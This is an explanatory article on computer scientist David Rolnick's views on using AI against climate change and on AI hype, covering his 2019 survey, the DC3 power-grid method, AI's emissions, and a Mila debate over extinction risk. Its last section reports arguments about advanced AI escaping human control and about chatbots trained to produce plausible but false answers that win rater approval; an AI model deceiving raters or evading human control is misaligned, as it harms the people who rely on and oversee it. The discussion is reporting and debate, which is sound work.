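# David Rolnick's views on steering AI toward beneficial uses and against AI hype

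## Rolnick's work and his 2019 case for using machine learning on climate change

David Rolnick is a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal and at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, best known for his work on AI and climate change. Since 2019 he has argued that AI can help societies cut emissions and cope with a warmer climate, but only alongside other tools, and only if people choose to use it that way. According to his UE Forum biography, he received a doctorate in applied mathematics from MIT in 2018, under Nir Shavit, Max Tegmark and Ed Boyden, and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Pennsylvania with Konrad Körding. He is now an assistant professor at McGill and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. Mila's page on him lists research topics from the theory of machine learning to forest monitoring.

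He also chairs Climate Change AI, a nonprofit he founded with Priya Donti, then a doctoral student working on electricity systems at Carnegie Mellon, and Lynn Kaack, then a climate-policy researcher at ETH Zürich. It started in June 2019, according to Fast Forward's *Tech Nonprofit Job Board*, and became a registered US nonprofit in 2021. It funds research and runs workshops and a summer school. In its first year, Rolnick was lead organiser of the first climate workshops at three leading AI conferences and of an event at the UN climate conference, according to MIT Technology Review's profile *David Rolnick*. His reason for recruiting AI researchers was fairly modest. "For many of us, our biggest lever is our work," he said in a 2021 press release from Climate Change AI. This is a claim about where computer scientists can be useful, and it can hold even if AI isn't the most important way to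 address climate change.

Machine learning lets a computer program learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. An engineer writing rules to forecast electricity demand might specify how much a cold Monday morning adds. With machine learning, the engineer gives the program years of weather and demand records, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its forecasts fit the records. Most of today's AI works this way, including generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. ChatGPT, the best-known example, came out in November 2022, after Rolnick had published the work that established his reputation. When he wrote it, he had in mind systems that mostly forecast, classified or controlled things.

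Rolnick uses two climate policy terms throughout his writing. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and adaptation means preparing for the effects of climate change that are coming anyway.

### The paper

The project began in conversations at Mila with Yoshua Bengio, the institute's founder and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Rolnick told the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Not Cool Ep 16* (2019) that many people in machine learning were "desperate to do good" and did not know how. He lacked the expertise to advise them across energy, farming, transport and other fields, so he looked for co-authors who had it. Donti joined after speaking at a lunch Rolnick had organised at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

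Rolnick, Donti and colleagues first posted *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, a very long survey, in June 2019. Its 22 authors include the famous researchers Bengio, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Andrew Ng, who contributed expert advice. Rolnick conceived the paper and edited it with Donti, Kaack and Kelly Kochanski, a snow and polar scientist. A group of mostly junior researchers wrote the individual sections.

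The survey covers thirteen domains in three groups. Mitigation includes electricity, transport, buildings and cities, industry, farms and forests, and carbon dioxide removal. Adaptation includes climate prediction, effects on society, and solar geoengineering (deliberately reflecting sunlight to cool the planet). A looser third group, tools for action, includes individual choices, collective decisions, education and finance. The survey labels some applications within each domain "High Leverage", meaning that domain experts had identified a bottleneck that machine learning seemed well suited to address. It labels others "Long-term", meaning that most of the benefit would come after 2040.

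They label a further set "Uncertain Impact". Their example is self-driving cars, which might use less fuel per trip but lead people to drive far more. Economists call this a rebound effect, where extra use cancels part of the saving from efficiency. On the podcast, Rolnick called this label "high risk" and also applied it to unproven technology such as nuclear fusion and to side effects unrelated to the climate. Kaack's example of a side effect was biofuel crops that take land from food.

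Machine learning has the same few uses across the domains. It can turn raw data into information people can act on. The United States, unlike Germany, does not record where its solar panels are, so researchers have used machine learning to find them in satellite images. It can also forecast how much power the sun and wind will supply and how much people will use, which grid operators need to know. It can make existing operations less wasteful, for example by controlling the heating in a large building, and it can replace slow parts of a physical simulation, such as cloud formation in a climate model. Finally, it can speed up discovery by learning from past experiments which battery material or catalyst to try next. In a 2022 interview with Mila, Rolnick said that this does not replace lab work, though it might reduce the number of experiments.

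Rolnick was still using most of this list in January 2026. The slides for his keynote *AI and Climate Change* at the US National Academies cite the same paper and list the first four jobs almost unchanged, leaving out only scientific discovery.

The introduction to *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* emphasizes that machine learning "is not a silver bullet" and says that no single solution will "fix" climate change. The paper leaves out areas where machine learning has nothing to offer. It also points out that useful climate technologies had existed for years without wide adoption, so "humanity also must decide to act." The journal version, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in February 2022, strengthens this passage by adding that people also use machine learning in ways that make climate change worse, and that technology is no "replacement for other aspects of climate action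 such as policy".

They therefore advise computer scientists to work with experts in the field where the system will be used, partly because outsiders tend to pick problems that practitioners don't have. Outsiders also overbuild, "using powerful tools when simple tools will do the job." The journal version ends with a four-step roadmap (learn, collaborate, listen, deploy) and a warning that the most useful work is "not always flashy".

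### A worked example: scheduling a power grid

Rolnick's own research gives more detail than a survey this broad can on what it takes to make one application work. *DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) addresses a calculation central to running an electricity grid.

The power going into a grid must equal the power coming out at every moment. The operator knows, or has forecast, the demand at each point on the network, and has to work out how much each generator should produce and what the voltage should be at each point, at the lowest cost. Engineers call this problem AC optimal power flow. Write *x* for the demands and *y* for the full set of generator outputs and voltages. The task is to find the *y* that makes the cost *f(y)* as small as possible while meeting two kinds of constraint:

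- *h(y)* = 0: the power balances at every point, as the physics of alternating current requires.
- *g(y)* ≤ 0: no generator exceeds its capacity, and voltages stay within safe bounds.

Conventional solvers handle this well but slowly, and they scale badly to larger grids. Solar and wind power make the slowness a bigger problem, because their output shifts with the weather and the operator has to redo the calculation more often. An appealing alternative is to train a neural network (a machine learning model built from layers of simple adjustable units) on many demand patterns, so that it gives an answer in a single quick pass.

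A simple way to train such a network is to adjust it until the cost plus a penalty for breaking the constraints is small. Training will then push the network towards breaking the power balance slightly if that saves more than the penalty adds. This happened in the experiments, where the plain network's schedules had an average cost of 3.69 in the test's units, below the true minimum of 3.81 for schedules that obey the physics.

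DC3 stands for Deep Constraint Completion and Correction. The two steps are easiest to see on a toy grid where two generators must together supply exactly 100 megawatts.

In the *completion* step, the network outputs only some of the variables, and the equations determine the rest. If it gives 60 megawatts for the first generator, the second must produce 40. The balance holds whatever number the network produces. On a real grid the equations are too complex to solve by subtraction, so DC3 uses Newton's method, a standard procedure that finds a solution by repeated approximation.

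The completed schedule may still break a limit, for example if the first generator can produce only 55 megawatts. DC3 then corrects the schedule in small steps that reduce the violation, adjusting the other variables at each step to keep the balance. In this example, the two generators' outputs would move to 58 and 42 megawatts, then 56 and 44, and so on towards 55 and 45.

Both steps also take place during training, so the network learns to give outputs that will turn out well after completion and correction. This requires calculating how the completed variables, *w*, change with the network's own outputs, *z*. There is usually no formula for *w*, but the implicit function theorem from calculus gives this rate of change from the constraints alone: d*w*/d*z* = −(∂*h*/∂*w*)⁻¹(∂*h*/∂*z*). In the toy grid, *h* is *z* + *w* − 100, so both derivatives on the right are 1 and the result is −1, which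 means the second generator must produce one megawatt less for each extra megawatt from the first.

Donti and colleagues tested the method on a standard model grid with 57 nodes, using 100 demand patterns not used in training. They compared it with PYPOWER, a conventional solver, and with other neural networks. One of those networks also used completion, but it was trained to copy known solutions and had no correction step.

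| Method | Average cost | Worst break in power balance | Worst break of a limit | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PYPOWER | 3.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.949 |
| DC3 | 3.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.089 |
| Plain network | 3.69 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.001 |
| Network with completion only | 3.81 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.039 |

DC3 was about ten times faster than the solver and close to optimal, while the plain network was faster still but gave schedules that could not work. The zeros for DC3 are rounded averages, though. On 97 of the 100 cases, its schedules cost 0.22% more than the optimum. On the other three, they were up to 5.5% cheaper than the optimum, which Donti and colleagues attribute to slight constraint violations. Rolnick later told Mila that building in the constraints prevents "solutions" that would lead to a blackout. That claim is a bit strong, since three of the 100 schedules apparently broke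 constraints slightly, and an operator would presumably want to check each schedule before using it.

The speed figure also depends on hardware. DC3 ran on a graphics chip, and on an ordinary processor it took 0.906 seconds, hardly less than PYPOWER. However, the comparison favored PYPOWER by assuming it had a separate processor for every case. The test grid was also small, with 57 nodes, while national grids have thousands. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) cites DC3 as one of several attempts.

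A less-noticed result in the same paper fits Rolnick's general position rather well. On a simpler class of problem, with a smooth, bowl-shaped objective and linear constraints, DC3 was about nine times slower than OSQP, a conventional solver made for such problems, and its answers were about 10% worse. The paper included this task only as an illustration and called DC3 "overkill" for it.

If DC3 worked perfectly on a full-sized grid, an operator could update the schedule more often and perhaps rely less on the coal and gas plants that idle on standby in case the wind drops. But in the grid test the method minimises the cost of generation, not emissions, so on a grid where coal is cheapest it would find the coal-heavy schedule sooner. Whether the cheapest schedule is also a clean one depends on what has been built and on policies such as a carbon price. DC3 would not build a wind farm, string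 a transmission line or pass a law. Donti, who wrote the survey's electricity section, told the journalist David Silverberg in his *How AI can help fight climate change* that machine learning "fundamentally cannot take these actions" for governments and businesses.

### What Rolnick told the public

Rolnick said much the same in interviews, though he once overstated the case. In April 2020 Thomas (2020), in *Why Tech Plays a Crucial Role in Climate Change Research*, asked him whether people think of AI as a silver bullet. He answered that people tend to expect AI to solve all of their problems or dismiss it as hype that will solve none, and that "the truth lies somewhere in between." AI would be "only one component of changing the picture", and public policy had to give companies a reason to cut emissions as well as make money. He was less guarded about investors, who had lost heavily on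 green technology before. "There isn't risk when it comes to technology," he said, and the solutions would all be profitable in the long run. He added that a particular business could still be a bad investment, and that the technology was solid in "many of these cases". That still leaves some cases where it might not be, and the survey he had just led flagged a whole class of applications as uncertain.

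That December he again called machine learning "just one tool", this time to an audience of students and professors, according to Sustainability in the Digital Age's *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2020). He has applied the same reasoning outside climate. When The McGill Tribune asked him about software that reproduces human prejudice, he said "We cannot technology our way out of most biases", and that the remedy is human choices, as it is for bias anywhere else.

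In the 2022 Mila interview, Rolnick listed techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can by itself solve social and political problems, among the risks of his own field. He warned that "shiny new technological tools" can draw attention and money away from other climate action. In September 2025, he told Branswell (2025), in *AI for good*, that from the start he and his colleagues had wanted to draw people into AI and climate work while making sure that the field "wasn't based on techno-solutionism" and hype. He said people still end up "jumping at flashy tools" without thinking hard about when those tools will be useful to them.

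The 2019 text mostly supports Rolnick's account of the early days. The warning about silver bullets and the advice to prefer simple tools are both in the introduction, which also promises entrepreneurs a "wide-open space" and corporate leaders "massive efficiency gains". Rolnick was trying to recruit people and restrain them at the same time, and the 2019 text gives more space to recruiting.

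## His 2022 argument that AI's uses matter more than its own emissions

The 2019 survey was mainly about what AI could do for the climate. A year later Rolnick, Kaack, Donti and Emma Strubell, who studies AI's energy use, gave more room to the damage it could do, in *Artificial Intelligence and Climate Change* (2020), a policy paper for Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation. In June 2022 a slightly larger group, with Kaack as lead author, turned that into a framework, *Aligning artificial intelligence with climate change mitigation*, in the journal *Nature Climate Change*. The press release, Mila's *Is AI good or bad for the climate?*, lists its three categories:

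- Computing: the energy and hardware needed to develop, train and run AI.
- Immediate effects of applications, such as a building that uses less heat or an oil company that finds more oil.
- System-level effects, where AI changes how people behave or which technologies a society comes to depend on.

The effects further down the list are harder to measure, and the authors thought they might also be larger. A meter can record a data centre's electricity use, but nobody can measure how many shirts people would have bought without targeted advertising. Kaack warned in the press release that the easiest effects to measure are not necessarily the biggest.

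Rolnick presented the framework in Vienna that November, in a lecture also called *Is AI good or bad for the climate?* and subtitled "…it's complicated". He split the immediate effects into helpful and harmful applications, which made four parts instead of three. The helpful applications were familiar ones, such as forecasting and monitoring, but the other three parts were newer to his talks.

### How an application can raise emissions

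His main example of a harmful application was oil and gas. Companies search for oil by sending vibrations into the ground and using the echoes to work out what lies below. Rolnick's slide recommends a report by Greenpeace (2020), which describes how machine learning fills gaps in this data and speeds up its processing. Companies then drill fewer dry wells, and some deposits that were too expensive to exploit become profitable. As a result, more oil reaches the market, and its lower price helps it compete with clean energy. Kaack and colleagues had pointed out this second effect in 2020.

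Rolnick's slide gave an estimate of over $400 billion in "additional profit for fossil fuel companies by 2025" from AI and advanced analytics. The 2020 policy paper has a more careful version, that AI and other digital technologies "could generate as much as" $425 billion in value. Greenpeace attributes the figure to the consultancy Accenture. It probably comes from the World Economic Forum's *Digital Transformation Initiative* (2017), a white paper written with Accenture, which estimated the potential value of digital technology to the industry from 2016 to 2025.

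The figure was therefore a forecast of potential value rather than profit. Rolnick stated it more strongly as he repeated it. On MaRS's podcast *Can AI help build a more liveable city?*, he said that AI and analytics were "going to make" the industry an extra half trillion dollars in profit by 2025. This is an awkward figure for a critic of AI hype to use, since it is a consultancy's projection of how much digital technology might be worth to potential clients. The white paper also forecast that digitalisation would *cut* emissions by about 1,300 million tonnes over the decade, presumably because it counted the savings from leaner operations but not the emissions from burning any extra oil.

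Companies have since reported much smaller gains. Abu Dhabi's national oil company said AI generated $500 million in value in 2023, and Norway's Equinor reported savings of $130 million for 2025, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. The forecast works out to about $42 billion a year across the industry. Two companies' results aren't enough to tell whether the industry reached that figure, but Rolnick's point about the mechanism doesn't depend on it.

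He gave no figure for advertising. Recommender systems use people's past behaviour to predict which products they are likely to buy, and companies train them to increase sales. If people buy more as a result, factories and delivery vans emit more. Rolnick told Mila that such systems are "likely making climate change worse", and on the podcast he said they were "probably greatly increasing" consumption. The first claim is plausible, but the second needs evidence on how much advertising adds to total purchases rather than moving them from one brand to another, and he did not cite any.

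Rolnick also notes in his slides that companies often use AI to minimise cost, and the cheapest way of running something may not be the cleanest, for instance when labour costs more than energy. The power-grid method in his own research has the same limitation.

### Self-driving cars and self-driving buses

Self-driving vehicles are the clearest example of the system-level effects, and the 2019 survey had already included their possible rebound effect. If nobody has to drive, a long commute is less of a nuisance, and some people may switch from the train to a car.

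If a self-driving car cuts fuel use per kilometre by a fraction *s* and its owner travels a fraction *r* further, emissions are multiplied by (1 − *s*)(1 + *r*). With made-up figures of 20% less fuel per kilometre and 10% more travel, that is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, so emissions fall by 12% instead of 20%. With the same fuel saving, 25% more travel would cancel the reduction, and any more would raise emissions.

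Lock-in works over a longer period. A technology that reaches the market first can become so entrenched that alternatives struggle to enter. If cities rebuild themselves around self-driving cars, they will have less space and money for railways. Rolnick noted that lock-in can also be good if the entrenched technology is clean.

A self-driving bus needs much the same technology as a self-driving car to see the road and steer. Rolnick says in his slide that autonomous vehicles may reduce emissions in public transport but increase them in personal transport, and that the outcome "depends on goals as the technology is developed." The example illustrates much of his wider argument. If the same algorithms can raise or lower emissions, the harm isn't inherent in them, and people decide the outcome, perhaps without noticing. "The choices that we make implicitly as technologists can matter a lot,"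 he said in the press release. He added that "AI for Good" should mean "shaping all the applications of AI", not just adding some beneficial ones to business as usual.

The example is good evidence that either outcome is technically possible, but the record is less encouraging on whether society gets to choose between them. In March 2025, The Austin Chronicle's *AI at the Wheel, for the Masses* reported that autonomous vehicles were still almost exclusively a ride-hailing business. The companies funding the technology had chosen a market where passengers pay by the ride. A city that would prefer self-driving buses can't simply choose them if few companies are developing any.

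### Do the applications do more harm than the computing?

In the month ChatGPT came out, Rolnick told his Vienna audience that emissions from computing were "likely significantly smaller than application-related negative impacts". Two years earlier, he and his co-authors had described the most energy-intensive AI systems as "largely confined to research", which stopped being true almost at once. His claim about computing emissions therefore needs testing against newer figures.

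Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects them to use 950 TWh by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their demand rose by 17% that year, and Enlit reports a 50% rise in centres focused on AI. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so data centres used about 1.7% of it, including what they used for e-mail, video and other work besides AI.

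Whether this is a lot depends on the comparison. In his January 2026 keynote, Rolnick compared estimates of AI's energy consumption with total electricity figures for 2023: 29,479 TWh for the world, 4,249 for the United States and 126 for all low-income countries together. By these figures, data centres in 2025 used a small share of the world's electricity and about a ninth as much as the United States, but nearly four times as much as the low-income countries, where hundreds of millions of people live.

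The IEA's *AI and climate change* (2025) puts data centres' emissions at around 180 million tonnes of CO₂ a year, or 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel. The IEA expects them to grow by almost 80% over the decade in its main scenario, and to reach about 450 million tonnes, two and a half times today's level, if AI is adopted faster.

Until recently there were few comparable figures for the emissions caused by AI's uses. In August 2026 Will and Holly Alpine, two former Microsoft employees who now campaign against the use of AI in oil production, published a study with two economic modellers, *AI-Driven Productivity Gains Enable More CO₂ Emissions than They Avoid* (2026). They used a model of the world economy to estimate the effect of AI making both fossil fuel and renewable energy companies more productive. The net result was an extra 470 to 1,800 million tonnes of CO₂ a year, or 3.3 to 13.3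 times the emissions of data centres, according to Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables*. Those ratios imply that data centres emit about 140 million tonnes a year. With the IEA's figure of 180 million, the ratios would still be 2.6 to 10.

Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reports that emissions fell in the study's 64 scenarios only when AI did not raise fossil fuel productivity. The model leaves out possible breakthroughs in clean technology, such as fusion or long-duration storage. It also leaves out methane, and its authors don't offer it as a forecast, according to the news report *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions*. The results depend on how much AI is assumed to raise an oil field's productivity, and nobody has good measurements of that effect.

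Rolnick's claim holds up fairly well, but the evidence comes from one model of one kind of application. The margin could also shrink, because data centres in the IEA's faster scenario would emit about as much as the low end of the study's range. Nobody has measured how AI-driven advertising or self-driving cars affect total emissions, how large AI's rebound and lock-in effects are across the economy, or how much all the helpful applications have saved so far. Rolnick's statement on the podcast that there are probably "more negative applications of AI than there are positive ones" is therefore still a guess, as he called it at the time.

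### Who benefits from talking about efficient computing?

More pointedly, Rolnick claimed that large technology companies "may have incentive to focus attention on efficient computation" instead of re-examining what their algorithms do. He linked this to carbon accounting, in which companies sort their emissions into Scope 1 (fuel they burn themselves), Scope 2 (energy they buy) and Scope 3 (everything else, from suppliers to the use of their products). A company can cut its Scope 1 and 2 emissions with better chips and renewable power while continuing to serve oil companies.

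In 2020, Greenpeace similarly found that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all had contracts with oil companies and that their published footprints included none of the resulting emissions. It estimated that a single Microsoft contract with ExxonMobil could add as much as 3.4 million tonnes, about a fifth of Microsoft's projected footprint for that year. Google had said it would stop building custom AI for oil and gas extraction.

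But technology companies readily talk about beneficial applications. In *The AI opportunity for Europe's climate goals* (2025), Google's Annette Kroeber-Riel wrote that AI could help mitigate 5–10% of global emissions by 2030. Much of the attention to computing has come from people worried about the climate. The investor Andrew Beebe complained in Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026) that climate and clean-energy circles had for three years talked only about AI's energy demand. Data centres are now so unpopular that a company might prefer to talk about something else. Rolnick's suspicion fits this evidence better if it is narrowed to the claim that companies have reason to avoid discussing their *harmful* applications.

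### The case that the benefits will be larger

The best-known optimistic estimate comes from *Green and Intelligent* (2025), by the economists Nicholas Stern and Mattia Romani, with Pierfederici and other co-authors. They calculated that by 2035 AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year in power, transport and food, which together produce about half of the world's emissions. According to LSE, where Stern works, they concluded that these cuts would exceed the emissions from all data centres and AI, including AI unrelated to the climate.

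They compared a business-as-usual future with futures in which AI speeds up the adoption and improves the efficiency of low-carbon technology. In the power sector, for instance, AI raises the output that solar and wind installations get from their capacity by up to 20%. In food, alternatives to animal protein reach 8–14% adoption under business as usual, 18–33% with ambitious use of AI, and 27–50% with highly ambitious use, which would require a large contribution from AI and many people willing to change what they eat.

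The IEA has a lower figure for the whole economy, about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, which Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* cites with the warning that it is "not guaranteed". The estimates look like this side by side:

| What the estimate covers | Change in emissions (million tonnes a year) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres today, all uses (IEA) | +180 | Estimate from electricity use |
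| AI in fossil fuels and renewables, net (Public Citizen) | +470 to +1,800 | Economic model |
| AI across the economy by 2035 (Allianz, from the IEA) | −1,400 | Potential |
| AI in power, transport and food by 2035 (LSE) | −3,200 to −5,400 | Potential |

Stern and his co-authors weigh AI's helpful applications against its computing, which leaves out the two parts of Rolnick's four-part version that worried him most, harmful applications and system-level effects. Including the Alpines' highest figure would not cancel out even the low end of Stern's range of savings, so the optimists could still be right. But that depends on adoption, because the savings are what AI could achieve "if" people apply it effectively, while the oil companies are already applying it.

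Sterman and Turliuk (2026) add that AI's emissions are rising now, while its savings will come later. This creates what they call a "carbon debt", and the extra warming persists even if later savings offset the debt. Without climate policy, they expect rebound effects to erode or reverse the savings. Samuel Dotson of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objects in *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* (2026) that political will is what's missing, and that AI for climate work will always be a small fraction of the demand from new data centres. On that view, the savings can't justify the building boom, because most of them could be achieved without it.

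Stern said that without policy, the commercial incentives to use AI in the ways his study describes "may be weak". That puts him quite close to Rolnick, who thinks AI's overall effect could go either way. Rolnick's position is hard to refute because almost any outcome is compatible with it. Its practical content is in what he wants governments to do.

### What he wants governments to do

Rolnick's Vienna lecture ended with six recommendations for governments. They should improve data standards and data sharing, fund AI research according to its impact, and set up innovation centres where public bodies and companies work together. They should build AI skills in climate-relevant industries, government and civil society through training and staff secondments between organisations. They should establish good practice for participatory design, in which the people who will use a system or be affected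 by it help decide what it does. They should also consider the climate when shaping any new technology, even if it isn't usually seen as climate technology.

Several of these come from *Climate Change and AI* (Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and Donti, 2021), a report for governments. Its proposals included data task forces in the sectors that matter most for the climate, according to Executive Gov's summary. More data is still needed, since only 10% of the world's electricity consumption falls under open electricity data policies, according to Eco-Business. Nobody can train a model to help run a grid without data on that grid.

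The 2022 paper gives another reason for building skills outside the technology industry. A limited set of organisations holds most of the expertise, which the paper warns could shift power from public bodies to large private ones that control the data and know-how.

Although the lecture was about the harm done by bad applications, nearly everything on its list supports good ones. Kaack and colleagues called for tougher measures in their 2020 policy paper: carbon taxes or tradable emission permits to prevent rebound effects, climate rules for technologies such as self-driving cars, and mandatory reporting of AI's effects on emissions where feasible. Even these may fall short. In the Alpines' model, a carbon fee reduced the extra emissions from AI in the oil industry but did not eliminate them while fossil fuel productivity kept rising.

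## His response to the generative AI boom and the catastrophic-risk debate, 2023 to 2024

After ChatGPT came out, much of the public discussion of AI turned to large language models (LLMs), generative models trained on very large amounts of text and usable for many tasks. Rolnick's group did not work with LLMs and saw few ways they could make much difference to the climate. Lowey (2024) interviewed him for *AI tools are spurring climate action but also present a danger*, an article in Research Money, a Canadian publication on research and innovation policy. He said that the media had given LLMs far too much attention, and that the great growth and interest in AI were in "the least productive kind of AI".

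Rolnick said that "the impacts of technology are not inevitable" because society chooses them, whether it means to or not. He had made the same argument in Vienna in 2022, and he again gave oil extraction, advertising and self-driving cars as examples of bad choices. This time he added that journalists also shape these choices, since they decide which kinds of AI the public hears about.

He expected AI to bring many "medium-sized" climate benefits across energy, heavy industry, transport, farming and forestry. He said even a slight gain in efficiency matters in steel and cement because those industries emit so much. For example, in a hypothetical industry that emits 2 billion tonnes a year, a 2% cut would save 40 million tonnes.

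Rolnick said the idea of AI "radically reshaping an industry is generally snake oil", and that the people selling it don't know what AI can do. In his view, AI "can speed up but not change the kind of work that you do", though he allowed that in some situations it "can truly be a game-changer". He also repeated that AI does not replace policy, and that any shiny new tool may look like a way to avoid harder decisions.

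His work with Environment and Climate Change Canada, a government department, shows what he meant by speeding up. Climate models can take months to run, even on supercomputers. One part of the calculation is radiative transfer, which is how radiation moves through the atmosphere. Rolnick's team used machine learning to approximate it much faster, with a slight loss of accuracy. "AI is essentially a way to cut a corner in the simulation," he told Do and Rutka (2023), in *Accelerating climate solutions through AI*. The department's scientists would still use a climate model to answer the same questions, but they would get the answers sooner.

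Some of what Rolnick told Lowey is factual, such as whether AI has reshaped an industry or whether LLMs have cut emissions, but "far too much attention" is a value judgement. "Least productive" is a bit of both, because he was measuring productivity by help to the climate, and he softened even that by adding that the help might be "more diffuse across society". Someone who cares mostly about medicine or software could accept all of his facts and still think that LLMs deserved the coverage. He also made the factual claim that this kind of AI was as likely to harm the climate as to help it, but he gave no figures.

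### Disinformation

Rolnick's most specific complaint about LLMs was that they make climate disinformation easy to produce. He said their developers had designed them "to create text that looks true", not to create truth, and that false content is far easier to make than true content.

This was a fair description of how chatbots worked at the time. Yoshua Bengio described the training in similar terms in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, an interview from autumn 2023. The model first learns to imitate how people respond in a given context, then learns to produce answers that earn good feedback. A false answer can succeed at both stages if it resembles what people write and the person rating it doesn't notice the mistake. Rolnick's description fits later models less well, because developers have also trained them on mathematics and programming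 tasks where a computer can check the answer.

Fake articles about wind farms do little harm if nobody reads them, however cheap they are to produce, and people were spreading false claims about the climate long before LLMs. Rolnick called the models' potential for producing disinformation "a danger", which seems right, but he gave no evidence that they had changed what people believe.

### Does AI only speed work up?

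Rolnick's claim in the interview that AI speeds up work without changing it has since been tested harder than his other claims there, and in mathematics it now looks wrong. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which was enough for a gold medal. The models wrote full proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

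A model that gets from a problem to a proof by itself is doing more than helping a mathematician work faster. Mathematicians still have plenty to do, but more of their work may be making sense of proofs they did not find.

Rolnick's claim is stronger where thinking is only one step in the work. A model might suggest ten times as many battery materials, but a laboratory still has to make and test them, and if it can't work faster, the extra materials will wait to be tested. Rolnick told Do and Rutka in 2023 that there would never be a world in which "we don't need physical experimentation".

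In software, too, a large speed-up in one step can produce a small one overall. Suppose coding is a share *p* of the work behind each new release of a program, and AI makes it *k* times as fast. The time needed for a release falls to (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k* of what it was. With made-up figures of 0.4 for *p* and 3 for *k*, that is about 0.73, so a team could put out about 36% more releases. Even instant coding would raise releases by only about 67%.

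By the same arithmetic, though, coding drops from 40% of the time behind a release to about 18%, and other tasks, such as testing and review, take up the rest. A programmer might reasonably say that AI has changed the kind of work they do. These bottlenecks support Rolnick's scepticism about sudden transformations of whole industries better than they support his exact words.

He was also speaking generally, about industries and the climate, where physical bottlenecks matter more than in mathematics. A mathematician can use a proof as soon as someone has checked it, but a better cement recipe doesn't help the climate until a company has tested it, found customers for it and perhaps rebuilt its kilns. AI's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about cement, although it does make "generally snake oil" a riskier claim about any industry whose product is mostly text or code.

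### The dispute at Mila over warnings of extinction

While Rolnick argued that LLMs got too much attention, others at Mila debated whether successors to these models could kill everyone. In this debate, catastrophic risk means the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Bengio signed it (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). The signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization". They also wrote that decisions about these risks "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is quite close to Rolnick's view that the effects of technology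 are a choice for society.

In May 2023, Bengio and hundreds of others signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Brauner and Chan (2023) wrote in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the signatories included more than 100 professors of AI.

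Bengio had changed his mind only that winter. He told Obsolete that he used to think dangerous AI was too far away to worry about, until GPT made him reconsider. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. Nobody yet knew how to make such a system reliably do what people want. Even if someone found a safe method, he argued, others could ignore it because the unsafe version was cheaper or because they wanted machines with interests of their own. He did not claim that extinction was likely, and he preferred the term "loss of control", which also covers smaller disasters. He saw regulation as a kind of insurance.

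His former student David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal and Mila, told Canadian MPs that the risk of extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field. By the summer of 2023, people were debating it openly. Three other Mila researchers, one of them also Rolnick's colleague at McGill, joined a Google vice-president in objecting to the May statement. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that making extinction a global priority would draw the limited attention of governments and researchers away from mass surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the effects of AI on workers.

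They also thought that extinction by a rogue AI was very unlikely. They argued that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting them, or changing the environment. AI systems do none of these by themselves, and they depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligent system could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories were all fully automated. That would take a long time, and people could intervene at each step.

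Their other main argument was that worrying about extinction resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. The usual way to weigh a risk is to multiply its probability by the harm it would cause. If the harm is infinite, the product is infinite for any probability above zero, so even the smallest chance of extinction outweighs every other problem.

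This is a good objection to treating extinction as infinitely bad, but the case for taking the risk seriously doesn't depend on that. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths, and a 5% chance means 400 million. In a 2023 survey cited by Obsolete, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe at 5% or more. Richards has little faith in such numbers because he thinks people make them up. He may be right, but then the disagreement has little to do with Pascal and is about how likely the catastrophe is and whether anyone can usefully prepare for it now.

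In their objection, Richards and colleagues wrote that extinction by a superintelligent AI is "not an impossibility", that research on it should continue, and that misuse of less capable AI could kill huge numbers of people. Richards later said he would have supported a milder statement calling extinction something researchers need to consider. The group also expected general-purpose AI to play an important part in clean power and climate analysis, so they were more optimistic about it than Rolnick, who found it the least productive kind of AI.

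Bengio rejected the idea that his warnings were a distraction. He told Obsolete that this was "not an honest argument" because "we don't have to choose." He compared it to making people choose between climate mitigation and adaptation, when both are obviously necessary. He had spent years working on AI's present harms himself, and the regulations he wanted would also cover cyberattacks, disinformation and human rights violations. He thought concentrated power was behind many of the present harms as well as the future ones.

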